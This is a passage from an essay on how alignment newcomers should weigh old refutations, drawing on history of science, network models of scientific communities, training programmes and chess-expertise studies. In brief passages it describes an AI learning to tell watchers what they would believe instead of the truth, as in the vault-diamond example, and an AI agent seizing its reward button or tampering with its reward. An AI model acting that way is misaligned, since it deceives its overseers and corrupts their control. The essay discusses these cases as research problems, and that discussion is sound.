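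Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected strongly. He thought that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, and that people with cleaner records have usually made no big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would still follow the general direction of his thinking before almost anyone else's. Another commenter considered Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between about 2004 and 2014, though he thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom was probably slightly better over the longer run. The commenter advised people to move their own probabilities towards Yudkowsky's without adopting his.

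Garfinkel later conceded that his main conclusion lacked support because he had not shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long experience. He also conceded that he should have explained how he found his examples, which he had come across while reading old papers and mailing lists. He had first planned to claim that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but he dropped this because he could not be sure that the examples were typical. He also considered removing the example about consistent choice. He still held that Yudkowsky's record shows a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

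His examples support that claim, at least for dates and probabilities. They cannot show how often Yudkowsky was wrong, and they are weak evidence about his objections to particular proposals, because someone can misjudge when a technology will arrive and still be right about why a design for it would fail.

### Good ideas and good forecasts

Garfinkel and Ngo were partly arguing about two different talents: noticing a danger others have missed and reliably estimating how likely it is. Garfinkel pointed out that the first person to take a theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some took them seriously early because they needed less evidence than others did.

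How much the forecasting matters depends on the decision. Rohin Shah, who led the 2019 experiment on learning human biases, gave the example of a funder choosing between AI and biosecurity. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everybody is useful only if AI does not kill everybody first. This work is therefore 5,000 times more valuable if the chance of doom from AI is 50% than if it is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard second-hand. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was lower than 99.99%, but the work is still ten times more valuable at 50% than at 95%.

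Ngo thought that people should instead give some weight to each coherent view of the world and see what it recommends. Suppose he gives a 10% chance to a claim on which Yudkowsky's research depends, and Yudkowsky gives it 90%. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, gives the result 30% of the weight, and gives his own view the rest:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

The research now looks about twice as promising as it did to Ngo alone, which would seldom change a grant decision. Shah found this a crazy way to compare projects, because it implies that no project can be more than about ten times better than another if its critics give its assumptions at least a 10% chance. He was right that some decisions depend on the numbers, but most newcomers to research are choosing a question to work on, and for them it matters more whether a critic has found a real weakness.

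Newcomers can often check a refutation for themselves. They can read Byrnes's objection to Silver and Sutton, look in the proposal for a step that prevents the agent from tampering with its reward, and see that there isn't one, without relying on Byrnes's record. Nobody can check a 99% chance of doom this way, because it sums up hundreds of judgements that the person giving the estimate has never written down. Accepting such an estimate depends mostly on trusting that person, and Yudkowsky's record is weakest on estimates of this kind.

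Deference can also determine what newcomers study before they have examined any argument. In the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, one participant described repeatedly telling stressed newcomers that they could do alignment research without mastering model theory or decision theory, which MIRI's work had drawn on. The newcomers had picked up the idea that they needed to master these subjects from a "figure of authority".

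Even a newcomer who wants to defer may struggle to work out what the critics' view was. One commenter on the 2026 review, who had spent a lot of time reading MIRI's writing, said he would have made bad predictions if he had deferred to what he took its view to be. MIRI's defenders told him that its view had been different. Barnett, who had collected quotations from two decades of essays and talks, got much the same answer.

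## When have refutations in other sciences closed off good work?

Hardly anyone returns to an idea that everybody has given up, so alignment is too young a field for us to see what it loses when people accept a bad refutation. Older sciences have had time to recover a few such ideas. Three cases involve a theorem about neural networks, a proof in quantum physics and a study of stomach ulcers. Like other famous reversals, they are no guide to how often refutations go wrong, but they show some of the ways it can happen.

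### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. One version, the Mark 1, had 400 inputs, 512 "association units" and eight outputs. Each association unit received signals from up to 40 inputs. Training changed only the connections leading to the outputs, so researchers call it a single-layer network.

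In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that networks of this kind cannot do certain simple tasks. The smallest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and a single output unit fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t.

Training can set the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t to any values. To compute exclusive-or, the unit has to meet four conditions:

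| x₁, x₂ | Should it fire? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0 ≤ t |
| 1, 0 | Yes | w₁ > t |
| 0, 1 | Yes | w₂ > t |
| 1, 1 | No | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

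A network with another layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One extra unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output fires if the first unit fires and the second does not. Researchers in the 1960s knew that networks with more layers could do more, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert's proofs did not rule out such networks. They offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and added that it was important to find out whether they were right. Many readers nevertheless took their book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end.

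In the 1980s researchers popularised back-propagation, a way of training multilayer networks by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting that connection accordingly. Developers train today's language models this way.

Most of the researchers had left before the book came out, so the book alone does not explain the years in between. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) traces what happened to the main groups. By the mid-1960s Bernard Widrow's group was applying its methods to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the research institute SRI dropped its neural network when the funding ran out in 1966, turned to robotics, and hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it the programming language that most AI researchers used. Rosenblatt carried on, but he could not raise the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff, who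 worked at the US Navy office that had supported him, told Olazaran that this was true well before the book appeared. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

Minsky and Papert were influential before their book was published. Many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, and Minsky had been a consultant to the SRI group. But Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt earlier, thought a bigger machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

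In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the familiar story, in which critics showed that researchers had to abandon neural networks, arose later and helped to legitimise symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. Papert himself wrote in *One AI or Many?* that the standard history casts him in something like a fairy tale. Olazaran assumes from the start that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, so his finding social causes here is unsurprising. But the dates when groups left neural network research do not depend on his theory, and they make *Perceptrons* look more like a contributing cause than the main one.

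### An assumption about averages

Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the odds of each possible result of a measurement. Some physicists hoped that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, which fix the result in advance. In a 1932 book the mathematician John von Neumann offered a proof that was widely understood to rule them out.

His proof depends on an assumption about averages. In quantum mechanics, for any two quantities A and B, the average of A + B equals the average of A plus the average of B, even if nobody can measure A and B together. Von Neumann assumed this would also hold for any state in which hidden variables fix every result. In such a state each quantity has only one possible value, which is also its average, so the value of A + B would have to equal the value of A plus the value of B.

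The spin of an electron illustrates von Neumann's argument against hidden variables. In suitable units, measuring the spin along any direction gives either +1 or −1. Let A be the spin towards the north and B the spin towards the east. Quantum mechanics treats A + B as √2 times the spin towards the north-east, so measuring it gives about +1.41 or −1.41. If hidden variables had already set A and B to +1 or −1, their sum would be 2, 0 or −2. Such variables are therefore impossible if, as von Neumann assumed, the value of A + B must equal the sum of the values of A and B.

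The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that neither experience nor quantum theory justified the assumption. The physicist John Bell made the same objection in 1966, without knowing of hers. As *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) explains, there is no reason to expect the values to add up when nobody can measure the quantities at the same time. Measuring A, B and A + B takes three different experiments, and the results can add up on average but not in each case.

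According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), other scientists almost completely ignored Hermann's criticism of von Neumann's proof for nearly 30 years and kept citing the proof. *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* attributes the proof's wide acceptance to von Neumann's high reputation, which makes this a clear case of deference. David Bohm's working hidden-variable theory, published in 1952, did more to reopen the question than Hermann's argument. *Hidden Variables* (2024) credits it with setting off the wave of papers that criticised von Neumann.

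Historians and physicists still disagree about whether von Neumann made a mistake. Dieks argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) that von Neumann never claimed to exclude all hidden variables, only those that fit within the framework of quantum theory. Mermin and Schack reject this reading in *Homer nodded* (2018) and agree with Hermann and Bell that the proof has a gap. If Dieks is right, the case resembles that of *Perceptrons*, where readers took a sound but limited result to show more than it did. If Dieks is wrong, readers trusted a faulty proof because of who had written it.

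It is harder to say how much research the proof prevented. Louis de Broglie had presented a hidden-variable theory in 1927 but gave it up before von Neumann's book appeared. Bell's challenge to the proof also led to a better refutation. After finding the gap, he proved an important theorem against hidden variables that does not rely on von Neumann's assumption.

### Stomachs without bacteria

For much of the twentieth century most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, although some had suspected bacteria since the 1870s. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from 1,180 people. He concluded that earlier researchers had seen contamination.

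Palmer had used a stain that does not show the bacteria well. Robin Warren saw them in 1979 using a silver stain, and he and Barry Marshall later argued that they cause most ulcers. When Marshall could not convince his colleagues, he drank a culture of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Researchers had apparently given up on the bacterial theory of ulcers before Palmer's 1954 study, which is usually said to have ended work on the theory for a generation. To test the usual account, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before 1954. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of these discussed them in any detail, while 145 used the word "acid" or a related term.

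They had several reasons. Early supporters of the theory had blamed the wrong microbes, and nobody could repeat their results. Surgeons had learned to treat ulcers by cutting a nerve that controls acid, and doctors increasingly suspected stress. Radomski and colleagues searched only English-language papers in one database and could not count how often others cited Palmer. His study may therefore have had more influence than their figures show, but it cannot have caused people to abandon the theory, because they had already done so.

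Palmer's study probably did more to keep people from returning to the theory. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Marshall and Warren also met disbelief, partly because colleagues thought Palmer had settled the matter. *Perceptrons* may have had a similar effect, since a student in 1975 could read the book but could not easily see why the people at SRI had changed direction ten years earlier. Such a refutation affects newcomers most, because they may think it is the only reason their predecessors left.

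### What the Paris Academy refused to examine

Some questions do deserve to be closed. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines, or solutions to the problems of trisecting an angle, doubling a cube and squaring a circle. The three ancient geometry problems must be solved with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The Academy explained that in more than seventy years, nobody who had sent it solutions had understood the nature of the problems.

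The Academy was right, although it did not yet have the proofs. Pierre Wantzel showed in 1837 that the permitted tools cannot trisect every angle or double the cube, and Ferdinand von Lindemann showed in 1882 that they cannot square the circle. Physicists formulated the conservation of energy only in the 1840s. Von Neumann, by contrast, had offered a proof against hidden variables, and Minsky and Papert had a correct one about neural networks, so having a proof is not what set the Academy apart from these critics.

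One difference is that the Academy's refusal covered exactly the problems that the evidence was about. Everyone agreed on what would count as squaring the circle, and the decision did not apply to trisecting an angle with a marked ruler, which is possible. Readers of *Perceptrons*, by contrast, extended a theorem about single-layer networks to networks with several layers.

The evidence against perpetual motion was also much broader than Palmer's. The Academy relied on the principle that a force cannot produce an effect greater than its cause, which held throughout mechanics and covered every possible design. A working machine would have overturned a great deal of physics. Palmer's conclusion depended on one study that used an unsuitable stain, and a single observation with a better stain put it in doubt.

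The Academy's refusal would have done little harm even if it had been mistaken. It only governed what the Academy's own members would read, and an amateur who really had squared the circle could have convinced any good geometer with pencil and paper. A refusal to listen did far more harm to Rosenblatt, who needed money for a machine, and to Lykoudis, who needed a journal and official approval.

Alignment researchers also keep seeing the same ideas, as Wentworth complains, and they have as much right to protect their time as the Academy's members did. But few alignment proposals are as precisely defined as squaring the circle. Most are more like neural networks in 1969, when critics had refuted one version of a broad approach.

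### How a community gives up too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer story to introduce a computer model in 2010. He wanted to know whether a group of scientists could abandon the better of two methods even if each of them reasoned sensibly. In his model:

1. Each scientist starts with a random opinion about how often each method succeeds.
2. She uses the one she thinks better and tries it 1,000 times.
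3. She sees her own results and those of her neighbours in a network.
4. She revises her opinions using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, and goes back to step 2.

A scientist's opinion about a method consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like counts of remembered successes and failures. She initially expects a success rate of α/(α + β), and after seeing s successes in n trials she expects (α + s)/(α + β + n). The better method has only about one more success per thousand trials than the other, so luck easily hides the difference.

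The danger is easiest to calculate in a simpler version from 2007. Everyone knows that method A succeeds half the time, but nobody knows whether B's rate is 50.1% or 49.9%. B's true rate is 50.1%, but it still succeeds fewer than 500 times in about 46% of batches of 1,000 tries.

Suppose three scientists out of ten are 55% confident that B is better, and the other seven prefer A. The three try B and are somewhat unlucky:

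| B's successes in 1,000 trials | Confidence in B after seeing only this batch | Confidence in B after seeing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 51% | 46% |
| 485 | 52% | 46% |
| 490 | 53% | 46% |

If everyone shares results with everyone else, all three supporters of B fall below 50% and switch to A. The other seven see the same discouraging results, so nobody tries B again. Since trying A reveals nothing about B, nobody finds out that they were wrong. If the ten are instead arranged in a ring, each sees only their own results and those of two neighbours. As long as no two supporters of B are side by side, each of the three sees only one unlucky batch of B and keeps trying it. Further results can then correct the bad start and eventually persuade the others.

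When Zollman simulated such groups, the ring found the better method most often and the fully connected group least often, though the connected group decided faster. Stubbornness also protected a group. After seeing 480 successes in 1,000 trials, a scientist who started with α = β = 2 lowers her estimate from 50% to 48.0%, while one who started with α = β = 2,000 lowers hers only to 49.6%. Among very stubborn scientists, the fully connected group did best. A ring of very stubborn scientists often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds, because too little evidence reached them to change their minds.

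Zollman concluded that a community needs disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that habit, garbled messages and sparse contacts can all help groups by preserving different solutions for longer.

### How often does sharing results do harm?

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), using a much wider range of settings and running each at least 10,000 times. They found that limiting communication helps only when learning is especially hard, because there are few scientists, small batches of data or two almost equally good methods.

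With ten scientists and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage fell below 2% when B's success rate rose to 51%, and disappeared at 52.5% and above. The ring also helped larger groups less. With 100 scientists and B's original rate of 50.1%, the fully connected group chose the better method 99.12% of the time, and the ring 100%. But the connected group took an average of 20 rounds to settle, while the ring took 1,977.

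Even for hard problems, Rosenstock and colleagues think reducing communication is a poor remedy, because it makes people ignore good data when data are scarce. They would prefer to have scientists who keep exploring an unpromising method, or a rule about how much evidence the community needs before rejecting one. These measures let everyone see all the results without giving up on a method too early.

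The ulcer story no longer supports the model well either. Radomski and colleagues point out that if the field had already dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer's result spread, that spread can't have been the reason. They doubt that historians will easily find a better example. When a mistaken result spreads widely, more people can also notice the mistake, which usually leads to a controversy in which both sides carry on.

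### What carries over to alignment

Early alignment research only partly fits the conditions in which the model predicts trouble. It does resemble them, because until about 2018 the field was small, it had almost no experiments, and nobody could easily tell which proposals were better. But the early critics were mostly spreading arguments, not batches of results. An unlucky batch can only be outweighed by more data, while a flawed argument can be corrected by one reader who finds the flaw, without anyone having to try the method, as long as other people listen.

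For this reason the advice to communicate less does not carry over. Hermann had published her objection to von Neumann's proof, and two researchers had pointed out in 1940 that silver stains show stomach bacteria better. Palmer even cited their paper. Both corrections were available but needed a wider audience. Likewise, an alignment newcomer is better off reading both a famous refutation and the replies to it than reading neither.

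The case for a persistent minority applies better to alignment. Wentworth advises most people to leave unlikely ideas to one or two others. In Zollman's model, that would be enough to keep an idea alive if those one or two people exist and are able to continue. But they have to keep producing evidence, because a stubborn scientist in the model helps the group only by continuing to test B, not by believing in it. For most of the time when the early critics were writing, supporters of a rejected alignment proposal could offer little more than further argument. Their successors can often test an idea on a small language model.

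Another limit of the model is that both methods work about half the time. It therefore can't represent perpetual motion, where persistence would be a pure waste, or the possibility that every current alignment proposal fails on systems far more capable than people. Zollman's scientists lose about one success per thousand attempts by choosing the worse method, whereas Yudkowsky fears that a single failure could kill everyone.

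His fear concerns methods that people rely on, though. In the model, testing a method means relying on it, as when a doctor tries a new drug on her patients. An alignment researcher can usually test a doubtful method without relying on it, by trying it on a system too weak to do much damage. The argument for persistence applies to this kind of research, but it is not a reason to trust the method with a dangerous system.

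## Does knowing the old refutations help newcomers or hold them back?

A few people can keep a doubtful idea alive in a field by continuing to test it, but every newcomer still has to decide how much of the old debate to learn before starting. In 2022, two training programmes for alignment researchers took opposite approaches to this. One taught people to find objections faster, and the other tried to produce researchers with ideas that were new to the field.

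### Learning to attack your own plan

That summer Wentworth trained about a dozen people at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. One method he recommends for finding the holes in your own plan is the builder and breaker game. It comes from a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI to tell people what it knows. The game goes like this:

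1. The builder proposes a method.
2. The breaker describes a situation in which the method would fail.
3. The builder repairs or replaces the method, and the breaker tries again.

One person can play both builder and breaker. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The builder suggests training the AI to answer questions about the diamond, using cases where people already know the truth. The breaker replies that the AI may learn to say whatever a person watching the camera would believe. If a thief props a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, such an AI would report that the diamond is safe. The builder now needs a training method that distinguishes an honest AI from one that only predicts what its audience believes.

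The breaker only has to show that a failure is possible, a standard that worried the commenter moridinamael. This standard does little harm in the game because the builder always gets another turn. But a newcomer who reads a refutation in an old essay usually sees the objection without a reply.

Wentworth's group played a related game called the Alignment Game Tree. They also spent two days building a "shoulder John", an imagined Wentworth who comments on their plans, and a third day building one of Yudkowsky. In between, they argued in teams, and most of them changed projects several times.

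Wentworth's impression was that all this saved the median participant about three of the five years he thinks newcomers usually need. By the end, participants' project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further on. He calls this estimate very tentative. One reason to discount it is that he had just spent days teaching participants to predict his objections, so they would naturally bring him plans he found less objectionable, whether or not the plans were better. He also describes no comparison group.

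When a commenter asked what a planned shared house for new researchers in Berlin could learn from this, Wentworth suggested tracking how often people switch projects, since a switch often means they have changed their minds. He warned that the measure would stop working if people aimed for it directly. It also counts switches made for bad reasons the same as those made for good ones, so someone who gave up on imitation learning in 2018 because of the objections then in circulation would have counted as a success.

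Another commenter tried the "shoulder John" exercise at a conference and said it helped them turn away from their bad ideas, which they now saw as "research topics, instead of ideas". Hubinger had used almost the same words to defend such ideas.

### Whose concepts do people learn?

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied that the most important part of the exercise might be keeping the imagined adviser at a distance from your own thinking. His impression was that too many people were "training their shoulder Eliezers" and that this had, on average, harmed alignment research, because it led them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts.

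Wentworth answered that he had chosen the image of an adviser on the shoulder to help participants keep his and Yudkowsky's views separate from their own. He thought it had worked. In several conversations he disagreed with one participant, who told him that the imagined Wentworth had said the same thing. The participant had evidently predicted the objection and held a different view anyway.

This shows that the participant did not simply defer, but Kulveit was worried about concepts more than conclusions. Two people can disagree about whether an AI will seize its reward channel while both assume it is best described as a reward maximiser. Wentworth conceded that his example was not quite direct evidence on this point, so it only partly answers Kulveit's worry. The worry is plausible, but Kulveit offered no examples of the harm.

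A third commenter worried about the effect on the whole field. If a programme like this became the fast track, the most talented students would compete to get in, and soon few able people would be left who had not already heard a plausible explanation for whatever the field had got wrong. Wentworth replied that he gives trainees little direct feedback, which satisfied the commenter. This only partly answers the concern, because people can pick up a standard explanation from one another as easily as from a mentor.

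### A search for new approaches

Adam Shimi made a different complaint in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), that the field needs far more approaches than it has and that what mentoring exists concentrates on a few established directions. At Conjecture, an alignment company, he set up a programme called Refine to find resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking, teach them only the minimum, and give them a lot of feedback on their own ideas. The first group ran from August to October 2022.

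In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi writes that he had wanted the programme to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and by that standard he scored it zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research, but it was close to established work. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly.

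By other measures the programme did well. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. All said they would highly recommend the programme and thought it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants now understood the problem deeply, although some participants had worked in alignment before the programme.

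Shimi gives several reasons for the failure. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and LessWrong readers, so he was never going to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant was also weak in at least one of the traits he now thinks essential, such as tolerating the strains of independent work and admitting mistakes. And the programme spent much of its time on his own ideas about method. He had set out to get away from the established schools, but looking back, he would have included more of the old arguments at the start, through a quick tour of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in people's pictures of the problem.

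His verdict deserves some weight, but the result proves little. If a perfect programme turned one participant in ten into the founder of a new approach, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Refine also didn't test the idea of keeping newcomers away from the field's assumptions, because its recruits had mostly absorbed those assumptions already.

Like Wentworth, Shimi describes no control group. When a commenter asked whether anyone had statistics on programmes meant to produce this kind of researcher, he knew of none. A programme with more good applicants than places could learn a lot by choosing at random among the borderline applicants, then following up both those it admitted and those it turned away.

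### What chess players overlook

Better-controlled evidence comes from other fields. The most exact concerns the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea stops people from seeing a better one. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) asked strong chess players to find the shortest win in a position, with no time limit. The position contained a five-move checkmate that all good players learn when young, and a less familiar one that took three moves. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the familiar mate impossible. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second version.

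| Players (number tested) | Found the short mate with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 100% | Not tested |
| International Masters (6) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters (11) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A, good club players (8) | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B (8) | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C, average rated players (8) | Not tested | 0% |

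Candidate Masters did no better with the familiar mate on the board than average players did without it. The two groups differ by three standard deviations in skill, enough that the weaker player would almost never win a game. Twelve other experts, shown both solutions, badly underestimated the effect, guessing that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one.

The players said that after spotting the familiar mate, they had looked for a quicker one. But *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that when researchers tracked the eyes of a new group, the players kept looking at the squares that mattered for the mate they had already found, without realizing it. This makes Kulveit's worry harder to dismiss, since a trainee who sincerely believes that the imagined adviser is only an adviser may be wrong.

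The same results count against the idea that newcomers should stay ignorant of the old refutations. The grandmasters also noticed the familiar mate first, but they found the shorter one within seconds. The average players could not find the shorter mate even when the familiar one was removed. In this experiment, the familiar idea most hindered players who knew a good deal but not enough, and more knowledge helped players get past it.

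The comparison with alignment is loose in two ways. The players gave up their search after about eight seconds, whereas a researcher has months and can ask colleagues. The players were also misled by a familiar success, but a refutation describes a familiar failure. In a similar experiment where the familiar move was a blunder, every expert avoided it, so an old refutation is unlikely to lure anyone into the refuted plan. The objection itself, however, could mislead researchers as the five-move mate misled the players. Someone who sees a proposal to learn rewards from people may think at once of molecular smiley faces, feel that the matter is settled, and never notice that this proposal limits how hard the system optimises. The chess experiments make that plausible but did not test it.

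Designers can also fixate on a flawed design, at least when nobody has pointed out its flaws. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith asked people to design everyday objects such as a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them an example first. Those who saw the example produced designs with more of its features, including its faults. The example cup had a straw, and some people included one even though their instructions ruled straws out. These people resemble a newcomer who absorbs an existing research plan more than one who reads a refutation, because a refutation points out the fault. The result suggests that studying the field's current approaches could narrow newcomers' ideas more than studying its objections does.

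### Outsiders who win prizes

People who want newcomers to start afresh can point to outsiders who solved problems that specialists could not. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that the laboratories of 26 firms had failed to solve. The firms posted them on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions, and its users solved 49. In one case, toxicologists could not explain an odd result from their research, but a specialist in protein crystals could, using methods routine in her field.

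Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed 320 people who had submitted solutions and asked how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from one to seven. Each step further away raised the odds of winning by only 3.3%, an effect barely distinguishable from chance. Previous experience of similar problems made no significant difference. Women, whom the study treats as outsiders to the scientific establishment, did much better than men. But only seven of the winners who answered the survey were women, and perhaps women entered only when they were very confident.

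About 65% of the outsiders surveyed had doctorates, and those surveyed had chosen problems they thought they could contribute to. Among the winners, 72.5% based their solution partly or wholly on one that they or somebody else had already developed. They were new to the problem but knew another subject well, and it turned out to apply. Most newcomers who skip the alignment literature have no such solutions to bring, and Wentworth's impression that they converge on a few ideas suggests that not knowing the field is not enough to produce a new approach.

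The contests also had clear criteria, and the firm could test whether an entry worked. Nobody can test whether a proposal would align a system far more capable than people. If judges cannot pick out the one good entry among hundreds, a contest open to outsiders mostly produces more entries to read.

### After a leading scientist dies

Outsiders may also avoid a field because of who already works in it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. It compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist had lived.

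After a scientist died, the number of papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had offset the decline. Among the papers by non-collaborators, the number that ranked in the most cited 1% for their year rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers did not rise.

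Most of the extra work came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They took up its central questions but drew on other literature, and they were less likely to cite earlier work from the subfield. Hardly any of the dead scientists could have kept them out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on grant review panels for the main American funder of medical research, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are probably deterred by the mere prospect of challenging a luminary. The effect was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially distinguished scientist.

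This is the best evidence that eminence can hold good work back, and alignment has also had dominant figures. It is weaker evidence about refutations, because the study counts papers and citations, which cannot show whether the newcomers ignored old objections or had read and answered them. An indirect measure suggests that their papers seldom overturned earlier work. The newcomers were also mostly established scientists, and the paper includes a warning against applying its results to fields organised differently from the life sciences.

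If the lesson does carry over, it is about how newcomers encounter an objection, since they can learn the argument while avoiding much of a famous researcher's influence. Radford Neal noted that a written argument is easier to question than a mentor, who might look disappointed. For similar reasons, Wentworth prefers people to do his exercises with their peers.

### Read first, try first, or never read?

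None of these studies compared people who read the old refutations before starting with people who read them afterwards or not at all, so any ranking of the three approaches is a judgement from indirect evidence.

The evidence least supports never reading the old refutations. Refine's founder ended up wanting more of the existing arguments, the prize-winners mostly built on earlier solutions, and the grandmasters did best because they knew the most. The scientists who moved into a subfield after its leading scientist died cited less of its literature, but they already had years of training in another subfield.

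Reading old refutations first saves newcomers the most time when the refutations are short and exact. A newcomer can learn in an afternoon why an agent like AIXI would take control of its own reward button, and would gain little by spending months working it out alone. When an objection is vaguer, a newcomer may learn the verdict without the reasoning, and then see every later proposal as a repeat of the same mistake.

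It is probably best for most beginners to try briefly to solve the problem themselves before reading the old refutations. Someone who has spent a week writing down how they would align an AI can see which step of their plan an objection applies to and whether that step can be repaired. If Wentworth is right about first ideas, the attempt will seldom produce anything new, and its main use is to make the refutation easier to understand and question. A week is about 2% of a working year, so little is lost if the plan turns out to be an old one.

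Trying the problem before reading also carries a risk. The first idea that occurred to the chess players blinded them to others, and a newcomer's own plan can have the same effect. Wentworth notes that people let go of a plan more easily if they have a second or third to try. Newcomers can reduce the risk with little effort by sketching several different plans before reading anything.

Experienced researchers from other fields have reason to spend longer on their own attempt, because outsiders' contributions in these studies came from knowledge the insiders lacked. They still need someone to tell them what a solution would have to do. A commenter on Wentworth's post, who was senior in another field, proposed inviting such people to small workshops and pairing them with alignment experts, but admitted that the idea might be self-serving. The proposal fits the evidence from InnoCentive, where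 firms described their needs in detail and left the method open.

The people who most need to read more may be those who know the famous objections from summaries and conversation. Like the Candidate Masters, they know enough to recognise a pattern at once but too little to see past it. Another week of independent thought would probably lead them back to the same pattern, so they would do better to read the original argument and check what it assumed about the AI.

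## When should an old refutation bind a newcomer?

A newcomer who has read an old refutation carefully may still not know whether it is right, and has to decide what to do anyway. It helps to separate whether to believe an idea will work from whether to work on it, though people often treat these as one question.

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, which takes good evidence. Pursuing it means developing it, testing it and applying it to new problems. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that scientists often pursue ideas on grounds far too weak for acceptance, such as an analogy with something that worked elsewhere. Scientists even study models they know to be false, because they learn from them.

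Most refutations of alignment proposals are arguments against accepting them. They are a reason to stop work only if they show that the work is unlikely to be worth the effort, which depends partly on who would do it. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* (2012) that a scientist can judge a rival theory worth pursuing without concluding that she should pursue it herself. A field can therefore work on several ideas at once even if all its members agree about which is the most promising. Wentworth's advice to leave unlikely ideas to one or two people fits this view.

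### Why a field should back some unlikely ideas

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models from toy parts and guess. Everyone agrees the photographs give any one chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them. But only model-building could have revealed this structure, so the chemists never find it.

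Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group as a whole did badly. In one version of Kitcher's model, a method's chance of success grows quickly as the first people take it up and then more slowly:

chance of success = m(1 − e^(−rn)).

Here n is the number of people using the method, r is how quickly it responds to extra effort, and m is the highest chance it could reach with unlimited effort. If at most one of two methods can work, a field of N people does best to put

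n = (rN + ln m₁ − ln m₂) / 2r

of them on the better one, or everybody if this comes to more than N. With invented values of r = 0.05, m₁ = 60% and m₂ = 20%, a field of 100 people gets these results:

| People on the better method | People on the other | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60% |
| 85 | 15 | 70% |
| 61 | 39 | 74% |

Even if the second method could never have more than a 2% chance, the field would do best to put 16 people on it. But in a field of only 20 people, with the original values, everyone should use the better method. The early critics were few, so they had a better excuse than today's much larger field for concentrating on what looked most promising.

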